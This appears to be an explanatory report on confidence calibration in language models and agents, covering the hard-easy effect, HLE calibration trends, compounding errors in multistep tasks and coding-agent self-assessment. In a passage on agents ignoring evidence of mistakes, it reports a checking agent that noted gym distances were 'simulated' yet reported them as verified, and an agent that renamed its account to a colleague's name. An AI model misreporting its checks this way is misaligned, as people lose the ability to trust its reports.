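Removing the answer options seems to harm calibration mainly by making questions harder. Difficulty has a similar effect when the format stays the same. Models are usually less confident on harder questions, but their confidence falls less than their accuracy, so the same model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s.

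### The hard-easy effect in language models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their main analyses and tested eleven models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, but only 79% were.

This overall figure combines overconfidence on some question sets with underconfidence on others. The table shows averages over the eleven models for the four sets of ordinary exam questions.

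| Question set | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science, four options) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading passages, four options) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles, five options) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

Accuracy falls by 38 points from the science questions to the logic puzzles, but confidence falls by only 7. GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles, where it got 36% right, than on the reading passages, where it got 93% right.

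How hard a set is depends on the model. Four of the eleven models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, solved more than 95% of the logic puzzles and had ECEs of at most 0.15 on them. The other seven solved between 29% and 45% and had ECEs between 0.32 and 0.57. The set had only 86 usable puzzles, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance.

All four sets have fixed answer options, so good calibration on an easy exam doesn't reliably predict good calibration on a harder one, even in the same format.

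### Why confidence lags behind accuracy

The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. If a model has only a rough idea of how hard each question is, its best estimates of its chances of answering correctly will be closer to its average success rate than the true chances are.

Suppose an exam has 500 easy questions, of which a model gets 95% right, and 500 hard ones, of which it gets 35% right. If the model can't tell which questions are hard, it should state 65% confidence on every one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated over the whole exam, but it is overconfident by 30 points on the hard half and underconfident by 30 points on the easy half.

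Being able to partly tell hard questions from easy ones reduces a model's overconfidence on the hard ones but doesn't remove it. If the model correctly identifies three quarters of the easy questions and three quarters of the hard ones, it should state 80% confidence when a question seems easy and 50% when it seems hard. This is again perfectly calibrated over the whole exam. On the hard half, however, its average confidence is 57.5%, which is 22.5 points too high.

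A set of agentic tasks may resemble the hard half of the exam, so the same model could have an ECE of zero on the exam and 0.30 on the new tasks.

But regression to the mean doesn't by itself make a model overconfident on average over a mixed exam. Michael and colleagues attribute the overall 9 points of overconfidence partly to the number of hard questions in their sets. They also suggest that models, like people, can fail to recognize gaps in their knowledge, and that training on human preferences may reward confident replies.

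### A test that changes only the difficulty

The exam sets differ in subject, number of options and difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a set of 808 questions about life expectancy. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and gives the probability that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the minimum age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

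The researchers used US government life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age, to calculate the true probability that a guess was close enough. For a guess of 78 with a margin of 5 years, they added up the chances that someone alive at 25 would die at each age from 73 to 83. They didn't need to know when any particular person died.

With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points, while confidence rose by 46.

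The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models than in the six chat models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Mean ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Extra overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
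| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups' guesses were almost equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE. Claude Haiku 3 was the model least responsive to difficulty. Its overconfidence rose by 10 points for every 10-point increase in difficulty, which means its confidence hardly changed.

Some reasoning models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. A model judge found strong signs that the model knew specific values in 50% to 72% of the answers from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On answers with no such signs, the mean ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. Each of those three models gave only 35 to 45 of these answers, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 provide better evidence. They rarely showed strong signs of knowing the tables, and their ECEs were 0.037 (692 answers)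 and 0.071 (483 answers), compared with 0.084 for the best chat model.

It is less clear that reasoning itself caused the improvement, because the prompt asked every model to reason before answering and the two groups also differ in size and age.

### Does the best-calibrated model stay the best?

The reasoning models' advantage on LifeEval didn't extend to every other set. Michael and colleagues also gave the models existing answers to judge, about half of them invented, and told each model that it had written them. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in these answers averaged 96%, but only 52% were right. Its ECE of 0.45 was the worst of the eleven models.

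The calibration ranking of o3 changed greatly between question sets. It had the worst ECE on the science questions (0.15) and one of the worst on the reading passages (0.22), because it was underconfident on both. But it had the best ECE on the true-or-false questions (0.04) and on judging existing answers (0.02). A user who chose a model by its calibration on the easiest exam would have rejected o3, even though it was the best calibrated on two harder sets.

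### Can models tell which questions are hard?

LifeEval questions state whether the guess has to be within 1 year or 20, so their difficulty is easy to see. Most questions contain no such clue. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, the models could identify the very hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring also hurt performance most on problems the model had rated easy.

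*Beyond Confidence* (2026) estimates twelve models' success on standard and hard tasks from the models' ratings of effort. On the standard tasks, these estimates were too high for some models and too low for others, and the average error was close to zero. On the hard tasks, they were too high by 13 points on average. All twelve models moved towards overconfidence, though the estimates for Claude and one Qwen model remained slightly too low. Asking about effort instead of confidence therefore doesn't remove the hard-easy effect.

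### What a lower success rate does to a calibrated score

Even if a model distinguishes its successes from its failures equally well on two sets of tasks, the same confidence will correspond to different probabilities of success if the overall success rates differ. Bayes' rule gives the size of this difference and is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9.

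Among the answers with a given confidence, the odds of being right are the product of two factors:

odds of being right = base-rate odds × (share of successes with that confidence / share of failures with that confidence)

The second factor measures how informative the confidence is. If it stays the same on the new tasks, only the base-rate odds change, and therefore

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

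Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 exam questions right. Its confidence is 0.9 on 500 of them, of which it gets 450 right, and 0.7 on the other 500, of which it gets 350 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence was 0.9 on 56.25% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong.

The same model then attempts 1,600 harder tasks and succeeds on 480, a base rate of 30%. If it still assigns 0.9 to 56.25% of its successes and 25% of its failures, that makes 270 successes and 280 failures, so it succeeds on only 49% of the tasks it assigns 0.9. The formula gives the same result: the base-rate odds fall from 4 to about 0.43, so the odds of success on these tasks fall from 9 to about 0.96, a probability of 0.49. The success rate on tasks it assigns 0.7 falls to 20%.

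The model's ECE rose from 0 to 0.47, but its AUROC is 0.66 on both sets. This table applies the formula to other scores calibrated at a base rate of 80%.

| Stated confidence | Meaning at a 50% base rate | At 30% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

A user who wants at least a 90% chance of success would need a stated confidence of 0.99 when the base rate is 30%, and at a 10% base rate even 0.99 would fall well short. The adjustment is simple, but it requires an estimate of the new base rate, which usually means observing some outcomes on the new tasks. This dependence on the base rate also explains why a correction fitted on one dataset can give poor probabilities on another with a very different success rate.

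### When the questions themselves change

The formula fails if the confidence becomes less informative. Suppose the 1,600 new tasks involve popular misconceptions, and the model states 0.9 for 56.25% of its failures as well as 56.25% of its successes. It then states 0.9 on 900 tasks and succeeds on 270 of them, or 30%, which is the same as the base rate. The formula would still give 49%. Adjusting the scores can't help distinguish successes from failures here, because the model states 0.9 at the same rate for both.

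Overconfidence under distribution shift, a change in the kind of input a model receives, is a problem older than language models. Image classifiers trained on clear photographs, for example, often remained confident on blurred ones while their accuracy fell.

A distribution shift can make a model's confidence less informative without reducing its accuracy. For example, a model might answer 80% of questions correctly in both a familiar and an unfamiliar subject, but its confidence might distinguish right answers from wrong ones only in the familiar subject. Average confidence could still match accuracy in both subjects, and only a measure of discrimination such as AUROC would reveal the difference.

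A small test in *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) suggests that a model's confidence can be much more informative on some questions than on others. On 24 questions with numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.55 with whether it was right. On 12 factual questions, it stated a confidence of 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other, but only eight were marked right. A rule that sent answers with confidence below 80 to a person would have caught none of these mistakes.

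The evidence is weak, however. The first set used a confidence scale of 1 to 10 and the second used 0 to 100, which may have affected the results. The automatic grader also marked a correct list of Nobel laureates wrong because of a middle initial.

### Has calibration improved on Humanity's Last Exam?

*Humanity's Last Exam* provides the best-known record of calibration on very hard questions. Its 2,500 questions cover dozens of academic subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. When the exam launched in early 2025, models typically answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. By late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard run by Scale AI, which co-created the exam, answered 54.8% correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points.

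The calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. The leaderboard doesn't publish average confidence, but *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports it for four models. In each case it was within 3 points of the model's accuracy plus its calibration error. The table uses the paper's figures for o1 and o3, and estimates average confidence for the other models by adding their accuracy and calibration error.

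| Model | Right | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0% | 83 | 93% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 20.3% | 34 | 55% |
| Most accurate in August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | about 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | about 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | about 97% |
| Second most accurate in November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | about 67% |
| Most accurate in November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | about 94% |

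The estimates may be too high where the gap varies a lot between confidence levels, because squaring the gaps then makes the error larger than the average gap.

Calibration error fell by 44 points between o1 and the most accurate model of November 2026, while accuracy rose by 47 points. Estimated average confidence hardly changed, so higher accuracy can explain the whole improvement in calibration error. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been 54, slightly worse than its actual 51.

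The second most accurate model had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but a calibration error of 20 instead of 51, so its stated confidence was much closer to its actual success rate. Calibration on this exam has therefore improved for both reasons, but lower confidence contributed in only some models.

Lower confidence isn't necessarily more informative. Han and colleagues measured a calibration error of 34 for o3. When they instead gave each answer a random confidence between 0 and 100, the error was 36, which wasn't significantly worse. Han and colleagues also found no strong relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy. Its confidence was spread almost evenly from low to high, which reduces the error on any exam where most answers are wrong.

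The same habit made o3 look worse on easy questions. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, o3 got 96.7% right but had an average confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24. The smaller o4-mini was better calibrated than o3 there, with an error of 3, but worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, with an error of 57. Asking o3 to explain its confidence score reduced its error on GSM8K to 9, although it didn't provide the explanation.

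### Why the exam may exaggerate overconfidence

*Humanity's Last Exam* accepted questions only if several leading models had failed them or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. This selection can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 0.8 confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If an exam keeps only the 200 it got wrong, the model will appear overconfident by 80 percentage points. The effect should be weaker for later models, which weren't used to select the questions, but it probably remains to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the earlier ones.

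Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partially replicated the finding. Those subjects make up about 18% of the exam, so their errors would affect at most about 5% of all questions. This matters more for a model with a calibration error of 20 points than for one with an error of 80.

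The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists calibration error on this exam as one of six tests in the organisation's Risk Index, which ranks models by how safe they are. A model can improve its result on this test just by answering more questions correctly. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right, so it would be overconfident by only about 20 points even if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

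## Why might confidence go wrong when a model acts over many steps?

Agentic tasks are often hard, so a model that is overconfident on hard exam questions will probably be overconfident as an agent too. Working in steps also creates problems that a single question doesn't, because small errors in confidence can multiply and each action changes what the agent faces next.

### How a small error grows

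Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and an agent has a 95% chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the agent estimates its chance at each step as 98%, the same calculation gives a 67% chance of completing the task. An overestimate of 3 percentage points at each step therefore becomes an overestimate of 31 points for the whole task.

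With these rates, the gap is widest at about 30 steps and then shrinks because both probabilities approach zero, but the ratio between them keeps growing. At 100 steps, the agent estimates a 13% chance of success when the true probability is 0.6%. Underconfidence grows in the same way. An agent that succeeds at 98% of steps but estimates 95% will underestimate its chance of completing the 20-step task by 31 percentage points.

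GPT-4o's ECE of 0.037 on SimpleQA with answer options looked almost perfect, but an error of that size at every step could make a forecast for a long task badly wrong.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) multiplied a model's confidences in its answers to chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K and TriviaQA to predict whether all four answers would be right. The ECE of these predictions was between 0.36 and 0.53, compared with between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers.

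### Are the steps independent?

As with the claims in a biography, multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the right probability of completing a task only if mistakes are independent. An agent that gets 95% of steps right on 20-step tasks would complete 95% of the tasks if it failed every step of the other 5%, but none if it made exactly one mistake in each task.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the formula

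P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between success at the first step and success at the second. If mistakes tend to occur together, ρ is positive and the simple product is too low. If they tend to occur apart, ρ is negative and the product is too high.

To see which happens in practice, Lin and colleagues ran agents for up to 50 steps on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The simulator has a planner that calculates how many steps remain, so they counted a step as correct if it didn't make the remaining plan longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives an expected 49% of attempts with no wrong step by then, but the actual share was 62%. Over all 50 steps, the expected share was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

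Mistakes therefore clustered, and the product was too pessimistic. How strongly they clustered depended on the definition of a correct step. Under the definition above, the correlation was only 0.04 for Qwen and indistinguishable from zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Under a stricter definition, which required progress towards the goal, it was 0.40 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama.

Mistakes may cluster because a model continues the pattern of its own earlier errors, for example by building on a bad plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates, from a manual reading of failed attempts, that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on the shopping test WebShop. These figures are rough because people can often disagree about whether a single step was correct.

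Clustered mistakes can't explain why an agent would be too confident about a whole task, because clustering makes the true chance of success higher than the product of the steps' individual chances. A large overestimate must come mainly from something else, such as overconfidence about each step. In the one set of four-question chains where mistakes did cluster, compounded overconfidence had about ten times as large an effect as clustering.

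### Can agents repair their mistakes?

Multiplying the success rates of the steps also works only if a single mistake ruins the task. Suppose the agent with a 95% success rate per step notices and fixes 80% of its mistakes. Then only 1% of its steps leave an unfixed mistake, and its chance of completing the 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. An agent that ignored these fixes when estimating its chance of success would be badly underconfident.

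*ReflectPO* (2026) reports that agents trained to recover from errors could, to some extent, identify their mistakes and recover from them without help.

But undoing a mistake isn't always enough to save the task. In the ALFWorld attempts that contained a wrong step, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length about 60% of the time, yet only 10% of Qwen's attempts and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agents using up their limited steps undoing the damage. Task difficulty may also contribute, since harder tasks would cause both more mistakes and more failures. The models' confidence gave little warning of the mistakes, as Qwen's average confidence in its action at the first wrong step was 86% and Llama's was 84%.

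Agents can also fail to act on evidence of a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In one run, an agent assigned to check the results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

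The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents catch their mistakes and succeed. People did not check Claude's annotations, but in 59% of the runs that had an earlier human label for where the failure began, Claude's choice was within one step of that label.

### Being right about a step and finishing the task

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Because it believed it had asked Alex, waiting was a sensible next step every time. It could have been highly confident in each step even though it had almost no chance of finishing the task.

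At every step, Lin and colleagues had their ALFWorld agents rate their confidence in the current action and in completing the task. The table shows average confidence minus the success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the task, steps 1–10 | −12 | +30 |
| Confidence in the task, steps 41–50 | +42 | +83 |
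| Confidence in the action, early steps | −23 | −11 |
| Confidence in the action, late steps | −31 | −13 |

Late in an attempt, both agents were underconfident about their actions and very overconfident about the task. A formula fitted to correct one kind of confidence would therefore have made the other kind less calibrated.

The agents' growing overconfidence about the task has a statistical cause. Successful attempts tend to finish early, so most of those still running at step 41 will fail. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task, with a 97% success rate, and 46 steps on the hardest, with a 14% success rate. An agent that gives the same forecast at step 41 as at step 5 therefore becomes overconfident, because its chance of success has fallen.

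A formula that used only the step number predicted success much better than the agents' own forecasts did. For Qwen, the formula had an AUROC of 0.76 and the forecasts had 0.53. For Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, so its forecasts tended to be higher when it was going to fail.

Overconfidence also grew in a stronger model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for answers to HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, it was overconfident by 25 points early on and by 61 points late. However, the late figure is based on only 13 forecasts, since most attempts ended within three steps.

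Confidence at the end of an attempt can still help rank attempts by their likelihood of success. *Last Step Matters* (2026) cites a result from ALFWorld in which final-step confidence predicted task success with an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for confidence averaged over all steps. But a good ranking doesn't make the probabilities accurate. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, argue that final-step confidence can be systematically too high, because an early mistake such as choosing the wrong tool may leave the agent confident in a wrong result. Mao (2026), in *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, suggests this could happen when a confident but wrong action produces a misleading result, which then makes the agent more certain at the next step.

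### When several actions are equally good

If a model splits its probability evenly between options A and B on an exam question, the split reflects uncertainty about which is right. But an agent may split its probability evenly between searching for a file by name and listing the folder's contents without any uncertainty, because either action will find the file.

Confidence signals based on the probability of an agent's actions can be far lower than its chance of success, just as the probability of a long text's exact wording can be far lower than the chance that the text is correct. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two good actions at each of ten steps, any particular sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024, even if every sequence completes the task.

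Such signals can also rank attempts in the wrong order. On a set of airline customer-service tasks in *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), the probability of everything the agent wrote had an AUROC of only 0.205 for predicting failure, meaning that failed attempts usually had higher probabilities than successful ones. Stated confidence did better, at 0.485, but was still no better than chance. Agents often repeated themselves in failed attempts, which may partly explain the high probabilities, since repeated text is easy for a model to predict.

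### Do tools make agents more or less confident?

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that the effect of tool use on a model's confidence depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, with a prompt that allowed it to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for maths problems. For each condition, they averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong every time, so a lower average is better.

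| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Python made it less confident in them, though its confidence was still high, at 0.87. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns results, which the model may take as support for its answer. They also suggest that the model treats having searched at all as a sign that it has researched the question properly.

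The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only on factual questions and Python only on maths. It also included only one small model.

Greater confidence in wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration overall, because search also produced more right answers. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training. If the model's confidence in its wrong answers is a rough guide to its average confidence, its overconfidence fell from about 72 to 52 points. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose less, its overconfidence estimated the same way was 67 points without search and 69 with it.

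### Calibration with and without browsing

BrowseComp tests models on questions whose answers are easy to check but very hard to find on the web. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) created a Chinese version, *BrowseComp-ZH*, with 289 questions. They conclude that search increases calibration error, consistent with results from the original test. For example, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 59 points when it answered from memory and 65 when it could search.

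DeepSeek-R1 became less confident when it searched the web, but its accuracy fell further. Its accuracy dropped from 23.2% without search to 7.6% with it, while its average confidence, calculated by adding accuracy and calibration error, dropped from about 82% to 73%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable web pages overrode what the model had learned in training.

Their other results give little reason to think that browsing generally harms calibration. The nine search products they tested had an average calibration error of 49 points, compared with 67 for the fifteen models without browsing. These are different systems, so the averages can't isolate the effect of search. The best product, OpenAI's DeepResearch, had an error of 9 points and an accuracy of 42.9%. Products that searched repeatedly were generally more accurate than those that searched once.

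On the original BrowseComp, models were much too confident, but their stated confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *BrowseConf* (2025), no model was right more than 53% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90% to 94%. Yet almost no answers with a confidence below 70% were right, while those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average answer.

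The effect of search also varies by subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of agents that forecast future events, found that search helped with economics and sports but was often useless or harmful for politics and for science and technology. It also cites a study in which search improved calibration on general questions. A tool therefore seems to help mainly when it returns reliable evidence for the task.

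### Judging one's own work

Agents that review their finished work usually do so in the same conversation where they did it. This may inflate their confidence, because models tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when a user supplies it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this difference for single answers in six open models.

On MMLU questions without answer options, the models were on average 19.6 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. They expressed this confidence in phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. The difference was 16.5 points when the models stated a percentage and 7.5 points for P(True). It also varied greatly between models. With the phrases, it was 34 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

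ECE was also higher for the models' own answers, by 6 to 18 points depending on the method, so the extra confidence didn't reflect better judgement. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats its own answer as reliable because it would otherwise have written a different one. They recommend presenting the answer as the user's before asking for the model's confidence. This lowers overconfidence, but confidence was higher for the models' own answers whether they were right or wrong, so the change may do little to help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

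None of these experiments involved agents. The effect could be stronger for an agent, whose record contains dozens of its own decisions, or weaker if the record also contains test results that contradict them.

### What can't a multiple-choice test show?

Researchers can detect some of these problems with multiple-choice tests. Models' preference for their own answers was even larger on MMLU with answer options, at 26.8 points on the scale of phrases. GPT-5.2 also showed the preference there. Researchers could also give a model a search engine during a multiple-choice exam and measure how its confidence changes.

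In a multiple-choice exam, the model's answer to one question doesn't change the next. The exam therefore can't show whether an agent's mistakes lead to further mistakes, or whether a misleading result of its own action makes it more confident. It also can't show whether the agent lowers its estimate of success as it runs out of steps, because a single question has no later stage. And because each question has only one right answer, the exam can't show how an agent's confidence behaves when several actions would work equally well.

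A multiple-choice test could ask which command an agent should run next. That would measure the agent's confidence in a step, but not its ability to recover from a wrong one. Two agents could give identical answers with identical confidence on every question, even if one repairs 80% of its mistakes during a task and the other repairs none. If both succeed at 95% of steps, the first would complete 82% of the 20-step tasks described earlier and the second 36%.

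## How well calibrated are agents when they are tested directly?

Agents usually overestimate their chance of completing a task, in some tests by more than 50 percentage points. Calibration is best for recent models on tasks that they mostly complete. Agents' confidence separated successes from failures fairly well when they searched the web, but barely better than chance when they fixed bugs in large codebases.

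### Three coding agents on 100 tasks

Kaddour and colleagues picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

A separate copy of the same model estimated the coding agent's chances of success. This assessor could read files but not edit them or run code. It saw only the task and the codebase before the attempt, the agent's record so far during the attempt, and the task and the finished patch afterwards. In one variant, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

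The table shows average confidence. The figures for "before" and for the bug search come from adding the published overconfidence to the success rate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
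| After the attempt, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After the attempt, the assessors were overconfident by 38, 55 and 34 points. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, but only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

Predicting each agent's overall success rate for every task would have given better Brier scores than the assessor's estimates (lower is better). For GPT, this constant prediction would score 0.23, while the assessor scored 0.33 before the attempt, 0.40 after it and 0.31 when it looked for bugs. The constant prediction would also score better than the assessor's best result for Claude (0.20 against 0.26) and Gemini (0.17 against 0.51).

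In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain these results. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Agreement between models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

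### An uninformative drop in confidence

Confidence fell during the attempt on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. These drops would not have helped a user decide which attempts to stop early, because average confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within about 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

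The drop still improved calibration at first. Between the first and second checkpoints, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, much closer to its success rate of 27%, and its ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.19. But its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, so its estimates were barely better than chance at separating successful attempts from failed ones.

Claude's average confidence then rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% for the finished patch. During the attempt, the assessor saw the unfinished work and was asked about signs of confusion, while afterwards it saw only the result. The 44-point gap on the same attempts suggests that an agent's measured confidence depends heavily on what the assessor is shown and asked.

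### Looking for bugs and recalibrating

Asking the assessor to look for bugs gave the best calibration of any method applied to finished patches. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

One case from Kaddour and colleagues shows how prompting a reviewer to look for bugs can improve its estimate. A patch for the book catalogue OpenLibrary, which turned out to fail, added a missing field to a list. The ordinary reviewer found this plausible and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the field again and gave it 25%.

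GPT's improvement, however, came from the bug search lowering its confidence almost equally on patches that worked (11 points) and patches that didn't (12 points). Confidence fell more on failed patches than on working ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), but neither difference was statistically significant.

A simple correction reduces calibration error more than a uniform drop in confidence does. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the observed chance of success, to GPT's ordinary reviews. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the curve doesn't change the order of the estimates. Because the ranking is so weak, most of the corrected estimates probably lie fairly close to 35%, so a user can learn from them how often the agent succeeds but little about which patches to check.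 Kaddour and colleagues don't mention keeping any tasks aside to test the correction, so the ECE would probably be higher than 0.01 on new tasks.

The AUROC figures are uncertain, because even GPT had only 35 successes. The 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT's ordinary reviews and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude's, so these agents' confidence could be anywhere from useless to moderately useful for ranking patches. The overconfidence is much more certain, because the margin of error on a success rate from 100 tasks is at most about 10 points.

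### Asking the agent that does the work

Barkan and colleagues ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, with up to 70 tool calls per task. The agent estimated its own chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. The prompt told the agent that it was being tested on its estimates rather than its success at the task.

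All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell. Differences in the models, tasks or prompts could explain this. It could also be because one study asked the agent doing the work how confident it was, while the other asked a separate copy.

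When an agent finished before using all 70 calls, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward, so the average at every step covers all the tasks. The Sonnet models' growing overconfidence therefore isn't caused by easy tasks finishing early and dropping out of the average, as it could be in the household simulation described in the previous section.

The Sonnet models' estimates were most informative early in a task. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which raised their AUROC. Their confidence then rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting value. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they reviewed their submitted work. Reasoning models were no less overconfident than the others and no better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them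 to do better.

The same study included a simpler test with 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success before writing any code, after a warning that failure would be "a very costly mistake". Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at making this distinction. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

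### When failure costs money

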